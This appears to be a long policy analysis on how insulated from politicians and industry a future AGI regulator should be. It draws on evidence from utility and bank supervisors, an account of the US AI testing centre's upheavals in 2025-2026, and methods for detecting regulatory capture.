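Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal mixes the two extremes. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a framework in which charter fees would fund the authority, so Congress could not easily cut its budget. But any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress itself, renewable every ten years. Every frontier developer would have reason to lobby Congress heavily as its renewal approached. The framework would also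 bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which is closer to Bagg's idea of reducing private power than to insulation.

None of these proposals distinguishes clearly between the decisions politicians should make and those they should stay out of. Elected officials have a good claim to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for AI's benefits, since voters can follow an argument about that, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular model passed a test. A law could require presidents and ministers to put any instruction about an individual developer in writing, and the authority to publish it within a few days. Politicians could still overrule an authority that had become too lenient with developers, but a developer could no longer rely on a private phone call to get a decision changed. A US president who could dismiss the authority's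 leaders might still get his way by hinting, so its staff would need protection for reporting the hint.

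## What evidence from other regulators says about insulation

Governments have insulated some regulators much more than others, so researchers can compare them. Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen noted in *Agency Design and Political Control* (2017) that scholars had argued for decades about whether an agency's design changes how it responds to politicians, but had produced little evidence. Most of the relevant studies are about electricity, banking or securities enforcement.

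### Electing the regulator

In some American states voters elect the officials who regulate electricity prices, and in others politicians appoint them. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) argues that appointment helps the utilities. Most people choose a governor because of taxes or schools, so a governor who appoints the regulators loses few votes by letting electricity prices rise.

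Suppose 2% of voters own shares in the local utility and vote on electricity alone. The other 98% want lower prices but choose a governor for other reasons. A candidate for governor who promises to favor the utility gains up to 2% of the vote and loses almost nothing. If the state elects its regulator separately, electricity is the only issue, and a candidate who makes the same promise loses by 98 to 2.

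Besley and Coate found that elected regulators were more favourable to consumers. According to a survey by Besley, an earlier version of the study compared average prices for households, businesses and industry in 40 states that had not changed how they chose regulators since the 1960s. He also mentions lower telephone rates in states with elected regulators, and a sharp fall in the value of life insurers doing business in California after voters there decided to elect the insurance commissioner. But the Californian measure also ordered price cuts on car insurance, so investors may have feared more price cuts.

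This research examines pressure exerted through politicians. An elected regulator is independent of the governor but very exposed to voters, so she is not insulated in the usual sense. The results therefore support taking regulation away from politicians who have many other responsibilities, but they are not evidence for making a regulator accountable to nobody.

We cannot learn what happens when a state changes its system by comparing states that never changed theirs. If states with cheap hydroelectric power also tended to elect their regulators, their low prices would look like an effect of elections. In *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, Guerriero (2006) tried to account for why states choose one system or the other. With that adjustment, electing the judges who review regulation still mattered, but electing the regulators did not.

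Households see the price of electricity on every bill, but voters would have no comparable way to tell whether an elected AI commissioner had approved a dangerous model.

### Longer terms and fear of complaints

Long terms are a more common form of insulation. Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) gives a reason they might help even if no politician pressures the regulator. In her model, an official wants to look competent, and the regulated firm knows when she has made a mistake. The firm complains in public, or "squawks", if she is too harsh, but keeps quiet if she is too generous.

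Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a utility should cut its prices. If she orders the cut, there is a 30% chance that the utility will publicly show she was wrong. If she does nothing, she has a 70% chance of being wrong, but the utility will never say so. An official who expects to need a new job or a reappointment soon therefore has a strong reason to do nothing.

Leaver compared American state electricity commissions in the 1980s. Commissions whose members served shorter terms reviewed prices less often, and households in those states paid higher bills. States with longer terms may also have differed in other ways or attracted more confident commissioners.

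The Federal Reserve's examiners had a similar reason to wait, and an AGI authority's officials would have one too. Long terms would help only if they covered those officials as well as the authority's heads.

### Two supervisors for the same banks

Comparing two regulators usually also means comparing two sets of firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two alternate every 12 or 18 months at most healthy banks with a state charter. Because the examinations follow a set schedule, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

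Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often, and state supervisors reversed some of those downgrades. The difference was largest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably depends most on the examiner's judgment. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this stricter supervision slowed the growth of new lending.

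The states' leniency seems to have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states whose rate of bank failures was one standard deviation higher. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to be in severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero and that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the trouble.

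In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues said that regulatory capture by the industry could explain some of the differences in leniency. In the 2013 version, they put more weight on local unemployment, which explained more than any other factor they tested, and on the states' shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hope of a job at a bank. A supervisor who is lenient with a bank because the town is losing jobs can look captured when she is responding to the same worries as the voters.

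Comparing state and federal supervisors therefore doesn't separate the two routes of influence from each other or from other factors. State supervisors are closer to state politicians and local bankers, and they have less funding. Banks can also choose their regulators to some extent by changing charter or location, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were. A developer could put similar pressure on an AGI authority by threatening to move its work abroad.

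The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments in response to the study. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one critic complained of bias because two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. Amit Seru, another of the four, replied that the ratings are confidential, so he could not have done the research without colleagues who had access to them. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging an AGI authority unless the law gave independent researchers a right to see its records.

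The study also qualifies the idea that two regulators are harder to capture than one. Before the rotation began, both supervisors examined each bank every year. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. A strict regulator loses some control when a lenient one takes every other turn. Fraccaroli (2020) notes that researchers have studied shared supervision much less than the choice between a central bank and a separate agency.

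*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) treats the states' leniency as established and uses the same rotation to study the start of the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank's place in the schedule partly determined how strict its examiner was. Banks that examiners identified early as troubled were likely to receive more scrutiny for the rest of the crisis. If AI regulation works the same way, a developer with a lenient first examiner could benefit for years.

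### Independent supervisors in other countries

The most direct test of insulation compares bank supervisors across countries. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) examines more than 3,000 banks and reforms that made supervisors more independent in about 40 countries between 1999 and 2019. The reforms include changes to who appoints and removes the head of the agency, how long the head serves, and whether the government must approve the agency's rules or budget.

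After a reform, a bank's share of troubled loans was about 2.8 percentage points lower. Banks did not become less profitable, but they lent less.

A later version, *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025), replaces the list of reforms with an index of independence for 98 countries. A one-unit rise in the index is associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in bad loans. This does not contradict the earlier figure of 2.8, which was for a reform rather than a one-unit rise in the index. The result holds for large and small banks, and for banks with and without political connections. It is less certain in a crisis, when a country most needs a firm supervisor.

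The result also depends on the choice of index. In a conference presentation, Fraccaroli and colleagues report that other researchers' indexes of supervisory independence showed no significant effect. They argue that those indexes measure something else, such as whether a supervisor is legally liable for its actions. They may well be right, but the finding is weaker evidence than it would be if every reasonable measure had produced it.

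Fraccaroli and colleagues focus mainly on pressure through politicians, who may want easy credit before an election. They warn that banks can still influence an independent supervisor through lobbying, bribes or job offers. But bad loans reflect all of these influences, so if independence had usually helped banks capture their supervisors more than it hindered politicians, bad loans should have risen after the reforms.

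However, a World Bank blog post about the later version says that independence "can even backfire" where supervisors are too powerful, possibly because the private sector captures them. The presentation says only that independence is less effective in such places. An AGI authority that could keep products off the market would be very powerful, so the average result for banks may overstate how much independence would help.

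Independence also seems to help more when the supervisor is the central bank. Sowerbutts suggests that a central bank may have better information about the health of the financial sector. If so, independence helps more when a regulator is well informed, and an AGI authority that had to ask the developers for most of its information would benefit less from it.

### What political connections buy

The SEC is formally independent, but Congress sets its budget. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections, through contributions and lobbying, were on average less likely to face SEC enforcement, and that those that did face it received lower penalties. Contributions to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC were more effective than other contributions.

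That last detail is the best evidence that companies exerted their influence through politicians. If connected companies were simply better behaved, it should not matter much which politicians they gave money to. But companies choose whom to support, and those that give to members of the relevant committees may differ from other companies in ways that also affect enforcement.

*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found evidence that seems to count against capture. The SEC regularly reviews companies' filings and writes to them with questions. Connected companies were more likely to be reviewed, and their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. The paper concludes that these results are inconsistent with capture.

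The two findings can both be true because reviewing a company is different from penalising it. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, a study of the Environmental Protection Agency, found that the agency investigated politically connected and unconnected companies about equally often, but connected ones were less likely to incur penalties and their fines were smaller. An AGI authority could likewise test every developer thoroughly and still treat a politically connected one leniently. Anyone checking it for favouritism should look at what happened after the tests.

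Such favouritism would be hard to correct in court. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, American judges have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

Thomas Lambert found a similar pattern among banks in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019). Regulators were about 45% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. If 10% of otherwise similar banks faced action, about 5.5% of the lobbying banks would. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse than banks that didn't lobby, which makes it less likely that they had merely given their regulators useful information.

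Lambert's study does not cleanly separate the two routes, since banks lobby both Congress and the agencies. Banks may also lobby because they expect trouble. Lambert used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of lobbying, but these require a factor that makes banks lobby and is otherwise unconnected to enforcement, and critics can nearly always suggest another connection.

### Why the results cannot simply be added up

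It would be convenient to count how many studies favour insulation, but they compare different things and have different ideas of a good result.

| Study | Comparison | Route of influence it tests | Sign of a good regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besley and Coate | Elected and appointed regulators | Politicians | Low prices |
| Leaver | Short and long terms | The agency itself | Frequent price reviews and low bills |
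| Agarwal and colleagues | State and federal supervisors | Both, mixed with staffing and local loyalty | Strict ratings and fewer troubled banks |
| Fraccaroli and colleagues | Supervisors with more and less legal independence | Mainly politicians, but the result includes both | Few bad loans |
| Correia | Companies with and without connections | Politicians | Equal treatment |
| Lambert | Banks that lobby and banks that do not | Both | Equal treatment |

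Correia and Lambert show that influence affects enforcement under existing arrangements, but not how much influence would remain if a legislature stopped companies from influencing the agency through politicians. Companies might spend the same money on the agency instead, by hiring its staff or paying for research it reads.

Governments also choose when to insulate agencies, and many of the banking reforms came in 2011 and 2012, probably in reaction to the financial crisis. Suppose 12% of a country's bank loans were bad after the crisis, and write-offs alone would have cut this to 9% within a year. If parliament made the supervisor independent that year, the law could appear to have caused the whole three-point drop. Fraccaroli and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect every country in the same year, but neither adjustment removes the effect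 of a recovery that happened mainly in the countries that passed reforms.

The law is also an imperfect guide to how independent a regulator is in practice. The finance ministry legally supervises Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, which scores relatively low for independence. Yet the International Monetary Fund found no evidence that the ministry influenced BaFin's supervisory decisions. Turkey's banking regulator is highly independent on paper, but the Fund saw several ways the government might influence it. If such mismatches were random, they would usually make the effect of independence look smaller than it is. They may not be random, though, because governments that respect a regulator's legal independence probably also respect other laws that keep banks sound.

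Low prices and sound banks are also only proxies for the public interest. A regulator could keep electricity cheap for years by leaving utilities too little money to replace old power stations. A supervisor could reduce bad loans by discouraging banks from lending to new businesses, and this may well have happened, since lending fell after the reforms. An AGI authority that blocked every new model would look completely free of industry influence on most of these measures, but the public might still be worse off.

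### A few developers and scarce experts

Electricity comes closest to frontier AI in the number of firms, because a state commission may regulate only a few large utilities. But there are dozens of commissions to compare, a utility's costs appear in its accounts, and many engineers who understand power stations have never worked for the utility being regulated. Banking has more firms and much smaller ones. In 1996, the banks that alternated between state and federal supervisors had average assets of $95 million or $160 million, depending on their type.

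None of these studies measured what happens to insulation as the regulated firms come to hold more of the expertise. That is the condition most likely to make an insulated AGI authority dependent on the developers. The research gives good reason to think that companies can soften enforcement through politicians, and some reason to think that independence has, on balance, helped bank supervisors. A legislature cannot conclude from it that independence would also help, on balance, a regulator whose senior staff had mostly worked for the firms it regulates.

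The finding that probably applies best to an AGI regulator is that state supervisors were more lenient partly because they lacked money and skilled staff. Political independence would not fix that. An AGI authority with the budget of the present American testing centre might behave like one of the weaker state supervisors, however well the law protected its leaders.

A national authority might also favor domestic companies, much as state supervisors seem to have gone easier on banks because they cared about the local economy. American officials could go easy on OpenAI or Google if they believed that the country's growth, or its lead over China, depended on those companies. Protection from the president would not remove that belief, because the officials would hold it themselves. An examiner from another country might be stricter, as federal examiners were with banks, because she would be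 less concerned about the American economy, although she might also want to help a developer at home.

Governments could try to find out by copying the rotation used for banks. Two public bodies, perhaps from different countries, could take turns leading the review of each developer's models. But five developers each releasing two major models a year would produce only ten reviews a year. If one body objected to 10% of models and the other to 20%, researchers would need about 400 reviews to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 40 years.

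## The United States AI testing centre in 2025 and 2026

The American testing centre now called CAISSI is the closest current example of an AI authority exposed to politicians. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Some of its senior staff came from the developers. No statute sets out its duties, and its director has no protection from dismissal. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the centre changed its name twice, lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing its findings.

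Most of these events are public, but much of the reporting on the White House's role in them relies on anonymous sources.

| Date | Event | What is on the record | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First change of name | The Commerce Secretary's statement | Nothing important |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves and Chris Fall replaces him | The department's choice of Fall | That the White House removed Burns, and why |
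| May 2026 | A notice about testing agreements disappears | The missing web page | That the White House ordered this |
| June 2026 | Public reports stop | The lack of new reports | Who gave the instruction |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | The department's confirmation | That his job was always temporary |
| By October 2026 | Second change of name | The president's order to say "super intelligence" | Nothing important |
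| October 2026 | Plan to move three officials to the White House | Nothing | The whole plan |
| November 2026 | Staff reportedly answer to a White House office | Nothing | The whole arrangement |

### A new mission and a four-day director

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American AI while keeping it secure. A body that has to promote an industry as well as test its products may treat it leniently even without lobbying, as the offshore-drilling regulator perhaps did. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department because Commerce exists to encourage economic growth.

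In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Transformer says the White House removed him four days into the job, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says he was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

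The usual explanation for the change of director is that the White House objected to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites The Washington Post for the claim that officials acted once they realised Burns had worked there. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. But relations were not uniformly hostile. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that on 17 April, days before the change, the White House described a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive as "productive and constructive".

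The reported objection to Burns was to one company, not to industry ties in general. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, remained the centre's head of AI safety. Burns's removal could still count as a check on industry capture, because he would have been judging a recent employer and its competitors, and an insulated centre might have kept him. But if officials had been worried about his loyalties, they could have made him sell any shares in developers and kept him out of Anthropic's cases.

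The removal may also discourage other experts from applying. A researcher would have to consider both the loss of pay and the chance that the president might quarrel with her former employer.

### How the centre went quiet

On 5 May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements allowed tests before and after a model's release. Developers could also supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model can do without the usual restrictions.

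The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message instead. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that deleting the page did not necessarily mean the tests were cancelled. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

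President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. About a week later, the Journal's sources said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Five months later, the centre was still not publishing them, according to ABC News.

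A complete halt to publication goes much further than classifying the details of a hacking test, which may be sensible. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but still asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

Both published assessments that Budd cites were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They reported security weaknesses and compared the models with American ones, so publishing them probably helped American developers. Stopping publication therefore hurt the industry too. The public mainly lost the chance to read an equally critical report on an American model.

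Developers could still describe the centre's work themselves. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted the restrictions two or three weeks later. Mitchell, in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but without a published assessment, outsiders could not tell whether the researchers had also expressed doubts.

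Developers that can choose which of the centre's findings to mention will mention the good ones. Readers could learn something from a developer's silence if they knew the centre had tested its model. But the deleted notice had been one of the few ways to find out which developers were taking part.

### Decisions move to the White House

The centre had little influence over the export restrictions, according to Transformer. Its staff seem to have tested the model days beforehand, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, wants a stronger centre, and its account relies partly on unnamed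 sources.

In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of cybersecurity weaknesses across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the centre was not on the list of participants.

Fall resigned on 20 July. Named Commerce Department spokespeople confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being. An unnamed official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had simply called him the next director. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks. On 8 November, almost 16 weeks after the resignation, Raman was still acting director while also running the rest of NIST.

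The centre became CAISSI after Trump told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST had already edited its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and news reports were using the centre's new name by 12 October. The new name followed a government-wide vocabulary rule, so it is much weaker evidence of the centre's purpose than Lutnick's change was.

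On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would chair it alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They would report to Trump and Wiles. None of the four named leaders worked at the testing centre.

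Eight days later, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the plan necessary. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, White House control began around the time Burns left, well before the executive order.

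In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing a later stage of the October plan. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine, because there may be no order or organisation chart to request.

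### Whether the changes favoured the developers

Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. The industry has sympathetic listeners there. Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his White House post earlier in 2026 but still advises the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as continuing his work, which included pushing for a federal law to override state AI rules. Transformer says Baasch also took the more industry-friendly side in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

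Yet these were not the officials who reportedly silenced the centre. Cairncross and Bessent had argued for giving security more weight in testing, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI was meanwhile urging officials to preserve the centre's power. The halt therefore looks more like a struggle between parts of the government than industry capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since no one has shown that developers caused it. Developers could still benefit from being spared embarrassment by the centre while it is silent.

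Giving security agencies more of the testing might reduce dependence on the developers. The NSA has its own cybersecurity experts, and probably few of them came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Mitchell, citing Axios, reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which would make it a customer of a company whose models it was assessing. The agency might also focus on flaws that threatened its own work and pay less attention to other dangers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

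The export restrictions show that White House control does not always help developers. The administration was willing to hold back the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But it had been feuding with that company, so the episode provides little evidence about how it would treat a developer it liked. Political control could produce harsh treatment for one developer and favours for another, which might average out across the industry to look like firm regulation.

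### Why OpenAI wanted the centre to survive

Some of OpenAI's support for the centre is public. In early June it published a policy blueprint asking the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told reporters that the centre could run sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies.

Self-interest could explain this. OpenAI already knew the centre, which could not stop a release, and might have found its existing relationships there comfortable. Analysts told the Journal that national security officials, by contrast, might judge a model risky and slow its release.

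OpenAI could equally want competent testers because incompetent ones might block a safe model or miss a dangerous one. In a separate statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asks for shared safety standards so that cautious developers do not lose ground to reckless ones, and says its own pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position has an honest reason to want a capable public body to check its rivals.

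The statement also suggests basing the standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures. If the centre adopted this measure without testing the alternatives, it would repeat what Sweden's energy regulator did when it endorsed an industry scheme. That could happen even if OpenAI proposed the measure in good faith.

OpenAI risks very little by asking the government to spend more on a centre without powers, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. Its support would be better evidence that it wants strict testing if it also backed giving the centre the power to demand models, delay their release and publish results that OpenAI disliked.

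### Britain's institute also answers to ministers

Like the American centre, UK AISI is part of a government department and lacks regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. Transformer reports that it contributes to regulators' work and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Developers credited it in their safety documents with finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and those documents listed none found by the American centre. It has also continued to speak publicly, issuing its warning about low-budget tests in July 2026, the month after the American reports stopped.

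Formal insulation cannot explain this difference, because neither body has much. UK AISI has several times the money and staff, and British ministers seem to want it to speak publicly. Its example lends some support to people who think moving the American centre closer to the president could bring it more attention and funding. Leung's second job puts a tester very close to the prime minister, and this has not silenced the institute. The danger in the American arrangement may come more from its secrecy than from closeness to the president.

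Britain is an imperfect comparison. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the companies that own the leading models are American, so a damaging report may carry less political risk for a British minister than for an American one. The institute's freedom also depends on ministers continuing to support it. A new government could tell it to stop publishing, as the White House reportedly told its American counterpart.

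The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write the American centre's duties into law. According to Transformer, this would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. But a president could still replace the director, and the centre would need a legal right to publish to resist an instruction to stay quiet.

### A testing body without regulatory powers

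In 17 months, officials changed the centre's name, director, public role and perhaps its chain of command, and they needed no new law to do it. This is good evidence that politicians can easily control an AI body that has no insulation, but it does not show that insulation would have made the centre tougher on developers. Under the earlier model of insulation, that depends on whether politicians or the centre's own staff were more likely to side with the industry, and outsiders have not seen what the staff would have published about American models.

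The centre's lack of powers also limits the comparison with an AGI authority. OpenAI might be much less friendly to a body that could delay its next model, and the White House would have more reason to interfere with one. Pressure from both would probably grow, but the centre's experience does not show which would grow faster.

The centre's files may contain some of the missing evidence, such as unpublished assessments and any changes that White House officials requested. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate what technology companies have done over the past two years. To find out whether the White House protected any developer, investigators would have to compare what the testers wrote with what officials did about it.

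## Judging whether a regulator has been captured

Investigators who obtained the American testing centre's files would still have to decide whether they showed capture. Complaints from interested parties are a poor guide. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) examines 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration and argues that the losers of a policy fight apply the label of capture differently from the winners. A start-up that fails to get an exemption and a campaign group that fails to get a ban may both say that OpenAI controls the regulator.

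A regulator that has not been captured will find that hard to prove. Bagley (2010), in *Protecting the Public Interest*, told a Senate subcommittee that capture is "neither easily identifiable nor readily falsifiable", because once a regulator is accused, almost any concession to a company looks like further proof. A legislator, inspector or journalist should therefore write down, before reviewing the evidence, what would show that the regulator has not been captured.

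### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move.

The account of the public interest has to be specific enough that evidence or argument could refute it. For example, "the authority must refuse any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon" can be checked against the models the authority approved, whereas "the authority should keep people safe" is too vague to test.

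Someone alleging capture needs a pattern of decisions to show that policy moved, since one odd approval could be a mistake. Cary Coglianese points out in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that nobody has settled how many decisions are enough.

Showing that the industry caused a policy is the hardest part because, as Coglianese points out, influence can't be observed the way lobbying can. An investigator can count a developer's meetings with officials, but has to estimate what the officials would have done without those meetings. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that kept new airlines out, probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Even in that case, they say, proof that the industry caused the policy remains elusive.

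Agreement between a regulator and an industry does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that few of the studies linking agencies' decisions to companies' wishes have ruled out other explanations, such as that the industry wanted what was also good for the public. For example, a developer and its customers both gain when a safe model goes on sale. Even influence can be harmless to the public, as it would be if Google persuaded the regulator to drop a test that would have cost $50 million and revealed nothing.

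### Signs of capture and the records that test them

Each of the usual warning signs of capture can also have an innocent explanation, and an investigator can tell which explanation is correct only if the regulator has kept the right records.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Records that help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings stay open for months | Too few staff, or a flaw that takes time to fix | The date, severity and deadline of each finding, and who extended it |
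| Testers drop a test after meeting the developer | The developer pointed out a real flaw in the test | The original test plan, minutes of the meeting, and a signed reason for the change |
| A rule repeats a developer's text | Both copied a common standard, or the text was the best available | Every draft, where its wording came from, and the alternatives |
| Several officials leave for one developer | That developer is doing most of the hiring | Each official's cases, new job, and date of first contact about it |
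| The authority grants exemptions without giving reasons | Publishing the reasons would reveal a dangerous technique | Every request, including refused ones, and a full confidential explanation |

Suppose four of five departing officials join the same developer. If that developer does 40% of the industry's hiring, there is about a 9% chance that at least four would join it without any favours. If it does 20%, the chance is below 1%.

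An outside body should receive copies of these records as officials create them, so that nobody can edit them later. But officials may then hold their important discussions off the record. Tai (2025), whose theoretical model uses drug approval as its example, suggests that stronger ethics rules may help more than transparency when an agency is at risk of capture. The model also suggests that some disclosure patterns that look like capture may be part of a design to limit industry influence over elected officials. An authority that tells a minister very little may therefore be protecting a developer, or it may be trying to stop a minister who has been swayed by the developer from influencing its decisions.

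### An invented case with 20 models and six objections

Suppose an authority reviews 20 models in two years and approves 19. Its testers object to six. The head of the authority refuses one of the six, approves another after the developer fixes the flaw, and overrules the testers on the other four.

The authority approves 95% of models and usually overrules its own experts, but a perfect regulator could have the same record, because developers will mostly submit models they expect to pass and testers make mistakes. If only two of the 20 models were dangerous, and the testers caught both but wrongly objected to four of the 18 safe ones, the head made the right decision every time.

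When a regulator overrules its own experts, that is a good reason to look further for capture. The FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its statistical reviewer did not support approval and its advisory committee voted overwhelmingly against it. Three of the committee's 11 members resigned. The American Conservative's *The Regulatory Capture of the FDA* presents the approval as capture, but the objections and resignations mainly suggest that the decision was wrong. They do not show that the manufacturer caused it. Officials might have approved the drug because patients had few alternatives.

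In the invented case, the investigator can start with the legal standard. Suppose the statute forbids models that give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The investigator sends outside testers the four disputed models and six undisputed ones, without telling them which are disputed. If the testers find that three of the disputed models break the standard and the other seven meet it, the head was right about one disputed model and wrong about three.

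The dates of the decisions may show whether policy changed. If the head sided with her testers on the first two objections and overruled them on the next four, something may have changed in between. But if the order were random, the two decisions in the testers' favor would still come first one time in 15, so the order is only weak evidence. The files might explain the pattern. Perhaps the authority had begun to accept developers' own estimates of how well their safeguards work, with no independent study to support the change.

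The investigator then has to connect the change to the industry. Suppose a developer's executives met the head in the two weeks before three of the four overrulings. If similar meetings came before 10 of the other 16 decisions, the three meetings are weak evidence of influence. If they came before only two of the 16, at least three of the four overrulings would follow a meeting by chance about 3% of the time. But a developer that hears about an objection will naturally ask for a meeting, so the objection might have led to the meeting even if the meeting had no effect on the approval.

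Drafts of a regulator's decisions are better evidence of capture than a count of meetings. Suppose the head drafted a refusal the day before each meeting and approved the model a week later. The developer gave her no new test results, only a memo, and she copied part of it into her reasons for approval. An email from the developer asking her to accept its safeguard estimates would show intent. Together with the failed retests, this would be strong evidence of industry capture in three cases. If the developer had instead brought her new results that seemed sound at the time, she would have made an honest mistake.

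### Safe models, weak laws and political orders

The same two steps, retesting the models and reading the drafts, can separate capture from its main rivals.

| Explanation | What outside testers find | What investigators find in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models | The disputed models meet a sensible standard | Good answers to the staff's objections |
| Weak law | The models are dangerous but legal | Advice that the authority had no power to refuse them |
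| Political orders | The models break the legal standard | An instruction from a president or minister |
| Overstretched staff | Some models break the standard | Unread evidence and missed deadlines, whichever developer is involved |
| Industry capture | The models break the standard | A developer's request, then a change that no new evidence supports |

A regulator with committed staff can still fail for lack of time. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* says that Congress, presidents and courts have imposed dozens of new procedural requirements on American agencies over about 30 years, and that agencies may be ineffective even when their staff are committed to the public interest.

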